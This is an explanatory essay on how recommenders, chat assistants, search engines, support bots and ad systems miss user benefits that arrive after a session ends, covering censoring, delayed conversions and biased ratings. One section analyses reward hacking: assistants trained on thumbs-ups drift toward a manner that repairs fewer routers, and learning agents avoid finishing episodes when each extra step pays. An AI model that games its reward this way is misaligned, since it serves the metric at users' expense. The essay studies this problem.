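# How recommenders and AI assistants miss benefits that come after the user leaves

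## What a product can observe and what it cannot

Recommender systems choose what people see next, such as a video, a song or the profile of a possible date. AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Companies tune both kinds of product on records of how people use them, and nearly all of those records come from inside the product.

The basic unit of these records is the session, one continuous period of use from arrival to departure. During a session, the company's servers log what the user does. A click, a reply or a thumbs-up becomes a behavioral signal when somebody treats it as a sign of value. Engineers combine these signals into a reward, the number they train the system to increase. The choice of signal matters. YouTube moved from click-through rate to watch time and session length around 2011 and 2012, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck recount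 in *Agentic AI* (2026). Clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails, and watch time also converted more directly into advertising. Other platforms settled on similar signals, including dwell time (how long someone lingers on an item), shares and comments.

Many of the benefits people want from these products come later, outside the product. A person who asks an assistant how to repair a router finds out whether the advice worked when they try it, and by then they may have closed the chat. An off-platform outcome is anything that happens to the user outside the product as a result of using it.

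OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." It adds that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return suggests that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are easy to log, but it is much harder to establish whether users did what they came for, and the statement gives no method for doing so.

### Value before and after the user leaves

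It helps to split the value of a session to the user into two parts:

V = V(in session) + V(after)

Users get some benefits before they leave, such as the pleasure of a song or the relief of a clear explanation. Other benefits come afterward, such as a working router, a good date, or a tax return without mistakes. Almost all the benefit of a song comes during the session, while almost all the benefit of tax advice comes later. A reward that engineers build from the session's log can include only the benefits that come during the session. It tracks later benefits only to the extent that they correlate with something the user does before leaving.

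*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward used at Pinterest, where people collect images of things they might cook, wear or build. The reward credits a recommended image for what the user does afterwards, until the session ends. It is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where each r is the value of an action such as a save or a download, and γ, a number no greater than 1, shrinks the credit for later steps. Leaving earns zero, so if a user saves a recipe, closes the app and cooks a good dinner, the dinner adds nothing to the reward, whereas saving five more recipes in the same session would have increased it.

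The engineers chose this reward as a stand-in for retention, the share of users who come back within a set period. It worked as intended in one live test, where weekly active users rose by about 0.1%. But a return visit is also an event inside the product, so even a reward that includes retention doesn't measure the dinner.

### Why sessions end

People leave because they succeeded, gave up, were interrupted or went elsewhere for help. Four people might ask the same question about a router, get the same answer and never reply. The first restarts the router and it works. The second can't follow the instructions and gives up. The third leaves to answer the doorbell, and the fourth asks another chatbot. The log is the same in all four cases, with one question, one answer and no further messages.

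Users describe each of these exits when researchers ask. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from students, along with the students' own reports of how they went. One student wrote that it felt like "too much work to continue troubleshooting" and stopped. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), participants whose conversations broke down restarted them or moved to another model, and some inexperienced users did not know that they could give feedback. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) followed people who used an agent for daily planning. They left the agent's last message unanswered in 109 of 336 conversations, possibly because they were not paying attention or because the agent sometimes moved on before they had finished answering. A study of web search, *Leaving So Soon?* (2012), found that one in five abandoned searches ended for reasons unrelated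 to satisfaction.

Engineers still have to interpret a user's silent exit, and they do so in opposite ways. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding dissatisfied users in conversations with AI agents, counts an abrupt exit, like a thumbs-down, as a high-confidence sign of dissatisfaction. OpenAI considers a short visit a frequent sign of success. In *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a test for map assistants, simulated users close the conversation with the same marker whether they are satisfied or frustrated. Only their parting remark ("thanks" or "forget it") distinguishes the two, and real users often leave without one.

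Statisticians call it censoring when observation stops before the outcome occurs, so that the record shows only that it had not happened yet. The router chat ends while the router is still broken, and the log does not show whether it was fixed later. An analyst who codes the silence after the last message as a success or a failure is recording an outcome that was not observed.

### Late, missing, or of unknown cause

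When people say that outcomes are hard to measure, they tend to group together three problems that need different remedies. The outcome may come late, it may never be recorded, or it may be recorded without anyone knowing what caused it.

A late outcome produces a delayed label, meaning that the true result engineers attach to a training example arrives hours to months after the example was logged. Advertisers face this constantly because a purchase may come weeks after a click, and they have formulas to account for purchases that haven't happened yet. Engineers can wait for the labels, but then they train on old data. Those who cannot wait use a surrogate, an early measurement that is supposed to predict the later outcome, as a mid-term grade might predict a final one. Pinterest's saves are a surrogate for return visits. A surrogate can safely replace the later outcome only under conditions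 stricter than a good correlation between the two.

Waiting longer doesn't help a product measure an outcome that nobody records. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examines 67 conversations in which people sought help with a purchase. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them. In 49 of the 67, the user never wrote again about that purchase. The other 18 contain 47 later messages, which ask about things like prices and cancellation terms, but none reports a purchase or a decision against buying. As Tannenbaum observes, the logs are consistent with everybody buying or nobody buying, so the true purchase rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

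The sample is small and mostly about hotels and travel, an AI assistant did the coding without a human check, and Tannenbaum's company sells measurements of how brands appear in AI answers. These are good reasons to distrust the percentages, but they barely weaken the argument about the purchase rate, which depends only on the logs containing no purchases.

Often some users do report back, but their outcomes misrepresent the rest if the chance of an outcome being recorded depends on the outcome itself. Such data are called missing not at random. A restaurant owner who reads only the comment cards, for example, hears mostly from guests who were delighted or furious. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, asked 5,400 users of a Yahoo radio service how often they rate songs. About 94% said they very often rate songs they love,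 compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on chatbots have the same weakness. The average rating estimates the share of good answers among those that users rated, but the company wants the share among all answers. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, say that users often rate less than a few percent of answers. They cite one deployment where raw feedback implied that 34% of answers were good and a statistical correction raised the estimate to 83%.

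Unhappy users do not necessarily speak up more than happy ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that roughly 75% of the thumbs ratings users gave Anthropic's Claude in late 2024 were positive. But that figure does not show that most users were happy. If 2% of users rate and 75% of those are pleased, the pleased share of all users could be anywhere from 1.5% (if every silent user was unhappy) to 99.5% (if none was). *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) makes the general point that recorded ratings alone do not usually determine the true average. Survey researchers can correct for people who do not respond, but only with outside information.

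Even when the company sees the outcome, because the user's hotel booking appears in its records, it still faces the problem of attribution, which is working out how much of the outcome an earlier recommendation or answer caused. The traveler may have wanted that hotel all along, and even a traveler who credits the assistant is guessing at what they would have done without it. In Tannenbaum's notation, the company needs to estimate E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the average difference between what users do with the assistant's help and what the same users would have done without it. Nobody can observe both for one person. The usual solution is a comparison group of users who don't get the help, ideally picked at random by the company.

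One outcome can have more than one of these problems. Pinterest can log return visits, but Wang and colleagues describe even these as "sparse, delayed, and only partially attributable" to any recommendation.

### Two assistants and a broken router

In a hypothetical example, two assistants each help 1,000 people whose router has stopped working, and only those whose router then works leave a thumbs-up.

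| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Routers that work afterwards | 800 | 500 |
| Turns per conversation | 2 | 8 |
| Share of successful users who leave a thumbs-up | 5% | 15% |
| Thumbs-ups in the log | 40 | 75 |

A team that treats long conversations as engagement and thumbs-ups as satisfaction will prefer B on both measures. Choosing B leaves 300 more of every 1,000 users without a working router.

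A's users may rate less often than B's because they leave the chat to restart the router and have no reason to come back, while B's users are still typing, with the button in front of them, when the lights turn green. The log contains only the number of thumbs-ups, which is the number of successes multiplied by the share of successful users who rate, both unknown. A's 40 thumbs-ups would fit 800 repairs with 5% of users rating as well as about 267 repairs with 15% rating. Morandi and Viswanathan had the same problem in simulations on a public dataset. Without outside information about who tends to rate, their models' estimates of quality were off by 22 to 33 percentage points. Rough knowledge of rating habits cut the error to between 4 and 13 points.

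Turn counts can mislead in real conversations too. Among the students' conversations that Ojewale and colleagues collected, 30% of those with follow-up prompts failed, compared with 12% of single exchanges. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user turns and successful ones 3.12. The mean satisfaction rating was 4.19 out of 5, even though 23.1% of the conversations failed at their purpose. The students chose which conversations to submit, so these rates are weak evidence about ChatGPT users at large, but they are reason enough not to assume by default that more turns mean more value.

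### Why optimization makes the error worse

A faulty measurement that nobody acts on only misinforms people. Some faults are harmless even when people act on the measurement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a score that equals the true value plus a constant. The ranking is still correct, so picking the top scorer picks the best answer. By contrast, the router log misses 760 of A's successes and 425 of B's, and this difference reverses the ranking.

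Training repeatedly pushes a system toward whichever manner ranks higher. Suppose an assistant starts out treating half of its 2,000 users in A's manner and half in B's. It repairs 1,300 routers and collects 115 thumbs-ups. Training on thumbs-ups eventually shifts it entirely to B's manner, after which it repairs 1,000 routers and collects 150 thumbs-ups. The score has risen by 30% and repairs have fallen by 23%. The log was already a poor description of what happened to users, and training on it left 300 more of them with broken routers. This can happen without any part of the system representing the flaw. As Wahi notes, keeping the outputs that score well is enough to make the system favor outputs that the score overrates.

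Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, had already found a simple version of the problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that many set-ups implicitly give the final state a reward of zero. If every earlier step earns a positive reward, the program does best by never finishing. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a test with three states, where a program can move back and forth between two of them for one point per step or move to the third and end the episode. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) notes that when the ending means success, the program avoids it and carries on. An assistant that earned one point per turn and nothing when the user left would get two points for A's quick repair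 and eight for B's slow one. The analogy applies only where rewards add up over a conversation. When each answer is rewarded separately, the ratings can cause problems instead.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a more general result, building on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on employees whose tasks are not all equally easy to measure. In their model, a system divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. An aspect whose true weight is w gets the effective weight λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it and only (1 − λ)w if it does not, where r is the reward for that aspect and λ is the degree to which the evaluation drives behavior. Effort therefore shifts away from whatever the evaluation leaves out. To use invented numbers again, suppose that in-session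 and after-session value matter equally (w = 1 for both), that r = 1 and λ = ½, and that value grows with the square root of effort. The best division of effort is then half and half, but the system puts 80% into in-session value, which the log covers, and 20% into after-session value, which it does not.

The proof assumes that each aspect of quality needs its own effort. That is too pessimistic for some products. A clear explanation may please the user now and also help them later, so a reward based on logs will do tolerably well for those products. The assumption fits the router example better, because the quickest repair sends the user away before anyone can record whether it worked.

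## Web search and customer service, where users leave in silence

For years, search companies counted it as a failure when a user typed a question, read the results page and closed the browser. The log looks much the same when a user reads a support bot's answer and stops writing, but companies that sell these bots count that as a success and sometimes charge for it.

Search engines existed to send people to other websites, so they took a click as a sign that a result was useful and no click as a sign that it wasn't. Support departments pay staff to answer whatever the bot can't, so they save money when a customer asks for nothing more, and they count that as a success. Neither rule depends on what happened to the person afterwards. Search researchers have much better evidence of how often such a rule is wrong, because they have been checking since 2009.

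### Good abandonment

Search engineers call a query abandoned when the user neither clicks a result nor searches again. They used to treat abandonment as a sign of dissatisfaction and worked to reduce it. But by the late 2000s, search engines were showing weather reports, stock prices and phone numbers on the results page, so a user who wanted tomorrow's forecast could read it without clicking anything.

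Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) named this case in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*. A good abandonment is an abandoned query where the results page met the user's need, so the user had no reason to click or rephrase. The three worked at Google and randomly sampled abandoned queries from one week of its logs in autumn 2008. They took 400 queries each from PCs and phones in the United States, the same in Japan, and 1,000 each in China. They included a query only if the user didn't click or search again for 24 hours.

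They then read each query, without looking at the results, and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it. Such a page could answer "1 USD in GBP" but not "free ringtones", because the user wants a download. They included doubtful cases, so they describe the shares as upper bounds.

| Abandoned queries that a results page could have answered | Mobile | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
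| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

The pages Google had actually returned clearly or possibly answered 70% of the mobile candidates and 56% of the PC ones. The mobile share was probably higher because opening a web page on a 2008 phone was slow and awkward. People seem to have used their phones for searches whose answers would fit on the results page, and 43% of the American mobile candidates were searches for a local address or phone number.

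These estimates depend on three engineers' guesses about what strangers wanted. One of the engineers describes searching for "iupui" while watching a team of that name play basketball, to find out which university it was. He saw the answer on the results page and put his phone away. Under their rules, they would have classified the query as a search for the university's website and scored the exit as bad. So even the upper bound could be too low.

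### Asking people, then watching them

The obvious way to learn why users abandon a search is to ask them. *Leaving So Soon?*, a 2012 study, did this with a survey about past searches and a question put to people at the moment they abandoned one. Satisfaction was a common reason for leaving, but one abandonment in five had nothing to do with satisfaction. If a user left to answer the doorbell, neither "good" nor "bad" is the right label, and a classifier that must choose one will be wrong about the results page whichever it picks.

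A search engine can't ask everyone who leaves whether they were satisfied, so researchers ask a few people and train a classifier to predict satisfaction for the rest from their behavior. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) did this for phone searches in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*. They gave 60 volunteers five small tasks, such as finding a sports score or a celebrity's hair color, and asked them to rate their satisfaction with each from 1 to 5. Ratings of 4 and 5 counted as satisfied.

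The volunteers rated tasks, but the classifier had to judge queries, so the researchers labeled the last query of a satisfied task a success and every earlier query a failure. This left 461 abandoned queries, and they had labeled 148 of them successes. For a larger sample, they took abandoned queries from the logs of Microsoft's assistant Cortana and paid crowd workers to judge from a screenshot and the neighboring queries whether the user had been satisfied. The first two workers agreed 73% of the time.

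The new ingredient was reading time. A phone shows only part of a results page at once, so the researchers divided the time spent on each view among the items visible in it:

reading time of an item = sum over views of (seconds the view lasted × share of the screen the item filled)

If an answer box fills 40% of the screen for ten seconds and then 20% for five more, it gets 4 + 1 = 5 seconds. The researchers also used swipes, scrolling distance and similar measures, along with older ones such as the length of the query and whether the user rephrased it.

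| Method | Accuracy on volunteers' queries | Accuracy on Cortana queries |
|---|---|---|
| No click means unsatisfied | 68% | 55% |
| No click and no rephrasing means satisfied | 61% | 53% |
| Query and session measures | 73% | 64% |
| Touch and reading measures | 70% | 64% |
| All measures together | 75% | 68% |

The 75% partly reflects how many of the volunteers' abandoned queries were failures, since a rule that called every one a failure already did fairly well. Touch and reading measures added two points to the query and session measures, and when the full model classified a query as satisfied, it was right 59% of the time. The 68% for Cortana looks better in context, because it is not far below the rate at which two human judges agreed.

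Total time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction, but what users looked at did matter. More time on answer boxes went with slightly higher satisfaction. More time on the ordinary results generally went with lower satisfaction, presumably because those users were still looking for an answer.

The researchers also deliberately left out which kinds of answer box were on the page, although including this would have raised accuracy to 78%. The search engine decides whether to show a weather box, so if engineers then tuned the engine to score well, it could end up showing weather boxes to everyone. Machmouchi recounts in *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction* that Bing started with a measure of this kind, which treated the presence of certain elements on the page as a sign of success. The company then combined online and offline evidence, and ended with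 a measure based on the user's behavior across the whole session.

### Using the guesses in live experiments

Search companies want such a classifier mainly for A/B tests, which show two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups and compare the results. *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) reports an A/B test on traffic from millions of users, in which counting good abandonment significantly changed the success metric.

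Microsoft's current version rests on better evidence. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) had trained judges watch video recordings of complete search sessions and decide whether each query succeeded. The judges found that 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned queries had succeeded and 6.5% of 5,009 clicked ones had failed. The sample deliberately overrepresents difficult sessions, so these rates don't apply to Bing's users as a whole, but they are enough to rule out giving all silent exits the same score.

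A model trained on those judgments then scores live traffic without the video. It counts an abandonment as a success when the user spent some time on the results page, didn't scroll far down it and didn't rephrase the query in a way that suggests a struggle. Its balanced accuracy on abandoned queries, meaning the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, is 0.68. The rule it replaced scored 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

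An error rate of about one in three sounds hopeless, but it does less harm in an A/B test than one might think. Suppose the model recognizes a share s of the true successes and a share f of the true failures, and that these shares are the same for both versions of the page. Then

measured difference = (s + f − 1) × true difference

With a balanced accuracy of 0.68, s + f is 1.36, so a true gain of 5 percentage points appears as 1.8 percentage points. The measured gain is smaller but in the right direction, and a company with enough users can still detect it. The measurement becomes unreliable when the new page changes s or f. A redesign that makes everyone scroll more will look like a rise in failures even if nobody is worse off. Microsoft partly guards against this by dropping the metric whenever a change affects how it collects the signals the metric needs.

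The metric changes decisions. In one experiment, clicks rose while estimated good abandonment fell, and in another the reverse happened. Based on clicks alone, the company might have shipped the first change and rejected the second, but instead it investigated both further.

The metric's validity is harder to establish. Hwang and colleagues compared it with sessions per user, which measures how often people come back, in 12 experiments where sessions per user had changed significantly. The two metrics agreed in seven experiments and disagreed in one. In the other four, the new metric did not change significantly. But return visits are also a behavioral signal, and nobody asked the users anything. The judges inferred success from recordings, where they could see somebody read an answer and leave, but not whether the answer was true or useful the next day.

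### When the page writes the answer

In 2024 Google began placing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, at the top of many results pages. They are meant to answer the question on the page itself, so they should produce many more silent exits, which will be good exits if the summaries work.

Users do leave more often when Google shows an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 American adults who agreed to have their browsing tracked in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced a summary. They ended their browsing session on 26% of the pages with a summary and 16% of those without. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

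Google dismissed the findings, calling the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative of its traffic. Pew had recruited its panel to resemble the adult population, which partly answers that criticism. A more specific weakness is that Pew reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some users may have seen a different page when they searched in March.

Summaries may also simply appear on the kinds of search that end sessions anyway. They appeared on 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of one- and two-word searches. Pew's *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports a regression that allows for the wording of the query and each person's habits, and sessions were still more likely to end when a summary appeared. By its coefficients, a summary raised the odds of ending the session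 by roughly 60 to 80% when the search was not a question, but only 20 to 30% when it was. That is a little odd if satisfied readers explain the gap, since summaries should be best at answering questions. But people were already more likely to stop after asking a question, perhaps because Google had long answered many questions on the page by other means.

The regression can't settle the matter because the data are observational, and Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim. A more basic problem is that the study counted a session as "ended" when someone left the browser for five seconds or more. That includes both people who got their answer and people who gave up, and nobody asked them why they left.

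Agarwal and Sen (2026) address the causal half of the problem with a randomized experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed the AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest were redirected to AI Mode, Google's chatbot version of search. Over 95% of the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

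Among searches that triggered a summary, 72% in the ordinary group ended without a click to an outside site, compared with 54% in the group where the extension hid the summary. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no summary, as expected. Agarwal and Sen have since revised the estimates slightly, to a 39.8% loss of clicks and a 34.5% rise in searches without any click.

They also asked participants to rate their satisfaction, the quality of the information and how easily they found it. All three averaged around 4 out of 5, whether or not people had seen summaries. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take traffic from publishers without measurably helping users. The same results could equally mean that users felt just as well served while opening fewer pages. The survey is poorly suited to choosing between these readings because it asked about two weeks of searching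 in general. Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches and caused a further 18% of those to end without a click, or about one search in thirteen overall. Even if many of those searches had gone badly, participants might not have remembered them when surveyed.

The share of all searches without an outside click was 50% with summaries hidden, 60% on ordinary Google and 70% in AI Mode. Satisfaction was the same in the first two groups but fell to around 3 in AI Mode, even though the most annoyed participants had probably already dropped out. Participants had not chosen the chatbot, and the many dropouts make the AI Mode group unreliable as an experiment. Still, clicks became rarer at both steps while satisfaction fell only at the second, so counting silent exits would have been a poor way to find out how these people felt.

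Satisfaction doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit of searches about pregnancy and baby care in which the summaries gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. A parent could read one of these summaries and leave satisfied.

### Why a long read can now be bad news

Older methods for estimating satisfaction relied heavily on dwell time. If a user clicked a result and stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds, engineers assumed the page was useful. When a summary appears above the results, the same 30 seconds can mean that the search succeeded but the summary failed, because the user found what they needed only on the page. It can also mean that the summary answered the question and made the user curious about something related, in which case the long visit is a sign that the summary was useful.

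Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, try to tell these cases apart with STaRS, a system that uses a language model. It receives the query, the summary, the text of any pages the user opened or saw listed, and a description of what the user did. It interprets each action separately, marks it as favorable to the summary, unfavorable or neutral, and then predicts a rating from 1 to 5.

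They built two datasets for this purpose. In a laboratory study, 31 people carried out search tasks and rated the summary after each query, for a total of 554 queries. The other dataset has 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, who answered a pop-up question below the summary. The researchers also trained the model on the second dataset by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it partly for predicting the right rating, but more for matching a stronger model's judgments of the individual actions. They used only judgments from attempts in which the stronger model had reached the right rating.

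In one example, a user searched for "Conference poster layout", had the summary on screen for 42.6 seconds and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". A version of the model trained without the reward for individual actions interpreted the long viewing time as a sign of thoroughness and the new search as a sign that the summary was not what the user wanted. The full version inferred that the summary was too wordy, but that the user had followed its advice about columns and moved on to colors. The user had in fact ticked "Too Verbose" but not "Not What I Wanted".

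The overall results are more modest. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.46 on the commercial data, compared with 0.41 for the best conventional model and 0.29 for a simple dwell-time rule. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and the average prediction missed by 1.08 points on a five-point scale. The correlation on the laboratory data was 0.41. Information about users' behavior does help predict ratings, because an untrained version of the system did worse on both datasets when the researchers withheld it.

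The commercial ratings are also subject to selection bias, because they come only from people who chose to answer a pop-up. And people gave them while still looking at the summary, before they had printed the poster. The researchers suggest using predicted satisfaction as a reward for training the system that writes the summaries. A system trained that way would learn to write summaries that please people while they read, as estimated by a model that explains a fifth of the variation in that satisfaction.

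### Customer service: silence as a sale

Companies that run support bots start from the opposite assumption, that a customer who leaves in silence got help. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, set a price of 99 cents per resolution for its bot Fin in 2023. It counts a resolution as confirmed when the customer indicates that the answer helped, and as assumed when the customer leaves after the bot's last answer without asking for further help.

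There is a decent argument for charging this way. A vendor paid per resolution earns nothing when the customer demands a human, whereas charging per message would reward it for prolonging conversations. Few people thank a bot, so counting only confirmed resolutions would miss much of the good it does.

But suppose a customer's card is charged twice. The bot replies with a link to the refund policy, which does not mention double charges. The customer reads it, finds no way to reach a person, closes the window and disputes the charge with the bank. This counts as an assumed resolution under the definition above, so the vendor gets its 99 cents and the support manager sees a higher success rate.

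Search research has tested nearly the same rule. In the mobile study, Williams and colleagues included a baseline, which they called optimistic, that counted users as satisfied if they neither clicked nor rephrased the query. It found 93% of the satisfied queries, but only 45% of the queries it classified as satisfied really were. That percentage may well differ for customer support, where the tasks are different, but the rule should still overestimate success there because it also counts every silent failure as a success.

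The usual repair is a window for repeat contact. The company waits, say, seven days, and counts the case as resolved only if the customer has not come back. This catches people who return to complain. How much that helps depends on two numbers that the company generally doesn't know. Call p the true share of silent customers whose problem was solved, a the share of unsolved customers who come back within the window, and b the share of solved customers who come back anyway, about something else. Then

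reported resolution rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 − a)

Suppose the bot solved 600 of 1,000 silent cases, and that 40% of the customers with unsolved cases and 5% of those with solved cases return within a week. The company subtracts these 190 cases (160 unsolved and 30 solved) and reports a success rate of 81%, when the true rate is 60%. The one-week window helps, since the company would have reported 100% without it, but 240 of the 810 reported successes are still unsolved.

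The company also can't use the 81% to work out what share of cases the bot solved. The bot solved 30% of cases if only 25% of customers with unsolved problems return, but about 75% if 60% return.

If the window is extended to 30 days, more customers whose problems weren't solved will return within it, but so will more customers whose problems were solved and who have new questions. If those shares rise to 50% and 20%, the reported rate falls to 68%, which looks closer to the truth. But the rate is now less useful for telling a good bot from a bad one. It moves by a − b points for each point of real improvement, just as Microsoft's search metric moves by s + f − 1, and a − b has dropped from 0.35 to 0.30.

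Worse, the company can influence a. Suppose it makes the contact form harder to find, and the share of customers with unsolved problems who return within a week falls from 40% to 20%. The reported rate rises from 81% to 89%, even though the company solves no more problems. A vendor paid per resolution has an incentive to prefer that design, whether or not anyone there thinks of it that way.

Li and colleagues in effect used a 24-hour window, since they sampled only users who neither clicked nor searched again in that time. They judged that about two thirds of the queries in the American PC sample were for something no results page could have supplied, so staying away for a day was weak evidence that a user had been helped.

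Returns can also be hard to recognize. The optimistic rule wrongly credited about 170 of the volunteers' queries, but only 80 of their tasks ended in dissatisfaction. So more than half of the errors involved people who had searched again, in words the rule did not recognize as a second attempt. A support system has the same difficulty when a customer writes first about "a wrong charge" and then about "my bank statement", or gives up on the chat and phones. Counting only returns on the same topic and in the same channel will miss many of them, but counting every return will penalize the bot for unrelated questions.

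A company that wants to know a and b can phone a random sample of its silent customers and ask whether the problem is solved. For some requests, its own systems already record the outcome, such as whether the refund went out, whether the customer logged in after resetting the password, or whether the replacement parcel arrived. A bot vendor could charge for those events, but it would have to wait for them to happen.

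## Advertising and purchases that come later

Advertisers usually want a click on an ad to lead to a purchase, which may come weeks later on a different website. The industry calls the purchase, or any other action the advertiser wants, a conversion, and the share of clicks that lead to one is the conversion rate. Software bids for each ad slot in an auction while the page loads, and it needs a predicted conversion rate to calculate its bid. If a sale is worth $40 to the advertiser and 10% of clicks lead to a sale, a click is worth $4.

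Bad predictions quickly lose money in ad auctions, which is probably why advertising companies have developed the mathematics of delayed outcomes much further than search or support companies have.

### Why "not yet" doesn't mean "no"

Engineers train the prediction model on past clicks, labeling a click 1 if a purchase has followed and 0 if none has. But a 0 may turn out to be wrong. As *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) points out, advertisers never observe a negative outcome, because a user who hasn't bought anything may still do so later.

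Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, analyzed the advertising company Criteo's public click records that Olivier Chapelle had used in a 2014 paper. About 30% of the conversions came within an hour of the click, but half came more than a day later and 13% came more than two weeks later.

Even short delays matter when software reacts quickly. *LDACP* (2024) reports that at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, the median time from seeing an ad to converting was 50 minutes for live-stream campaigns, and a tenth of those conversions took over three days. The bidding system adjusts its bids about every ten minutes. If it relied on the conversions recorded so far, it would bid too low, especially at the start of a campaign, when almost none have arrived.

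### Chapelle's model

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, accounted for purchases that come later by predicting both whether a user will ever buy and how long a buyer takes.

Let p be the probability that a user who clicks will eventually buy. Suppose that buyers' delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, which makes the mean delay 1/λ. The chance that a buyer still hasn't bought after time e is then exp(−λe). The log shows no purchase at time e either because the user will never buy, which has probability 1 − p, or because the user will buy later, which has probability p·exp(−λe). Adding the two gives

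P(no purchase by time e) = 1 − p + p·exp(−λe)

The chance that a user who hasn't bought yet will still buy is the "later" part divided by the whole:

P(will still buy, given no purchase by time e) = p·exp(−λe) / (1 − p + p·exp(−λe))

If the probability p that a user eventually buys is 10%, the mean delay is three days and one day has passed, then the chance that an eventual buyer hasn't bought yet is exp(−1/3), or about 0.717. The probability of no purchase so far is therefore 0.900 + 0.100 × 0.717 = 0.972. The logged conversion rate is 2.8%, and a user who hasn't bought yet still has a 0.072/0.972 = 7.4% chance of buying.

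| Days since the click | Conversion rate in the log | Chance that a user who hasn't bought yet still will |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 7 | 9.0% | 1.1% |
| 14 | 9.9% | 0.1% |

An engineer who treated the log as complete after one day would bid $1.13 for a click worth $4. The engineer could also rank ads in the wrong order. A second ad that converts only 5% of clicks, with a mean delay of half a day, would show a conversion rate of 4.3% after one day and look better than the first. Training on raw logs therefore favors ads whose conversions come quickly.

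The model estimates both p and λ from features of the user and the ad. A click followed by a purchase after delay d contributes p·λ·exp(−λd) to the likelihood, and a click without a purchase contributes the first formula above. Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the product of these terms. After training, engineers keep the estimate of p and discard the delay model.

Estimating how many people will eventually buy depends largely on when the recorded purchases happened. A conversion rate of 2.8% after one day fits a 10% chance of buying with a mean delay of three days, but it fits a 3% chance with a mean delay of eight hours almost as well. With the three-day delay, the first day's purchases are spread fairly evenly over the day, whereas with the eight-hour delay most of them come in the first few hours.

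The exponential curve describes the Criteo data only crudely. If half of all conversions come after the first day, a single exponential implies that fewer than one in 10,000 come after two weeks, but in the data 13% did. Chapelle's model does better because λ varies between clicks, and a mixture of fast and slow buyers has a longer tail. It still can't reproduce the daily rhythm that Yasui and colleagues found in the delays, which arises because people shop at certain times of day.

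### Waiting, or training at once

An alternative is to wait until the labels are nearly complete. On the Criteo data, a two-week wait would capture 87% of conversions, but the newest training example would always be two weeks old, and campaigns, products and prices change in that time. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019) reports that even a five-minute delay in updating Twitter's model for predicting clicks on video ads could badly hurt performance.

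So Twitter trained on every ad immediately, labeled 0, and added a second copy labeled 1 if the user later clicked. Suppose 1,000 people see an ad and 100 of them eventually click. The training data then contain 1,000 zeros and 100 ones, and the share of ones is b = 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The true rate is

p = b / (1 − b)

which gives back 10%. Ktena and colleagues also tried correcting the training itself, by giving each positive example the weight 1 + p and each negative example the weight (1 − p)(1 + p), with the model's current estimate standing in for p. In the example the weighted counts are 110 and 990, which again makes 10%. Neither version needs a model of the delay, but both assume that every click eventually arrives in the data.

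In live tests, the corrections increased revenue per thousand ad requests by up to 55% compared with uncorrected training. However, Ktena and colleagues warn that this measure also rises when a platform shows more ads.

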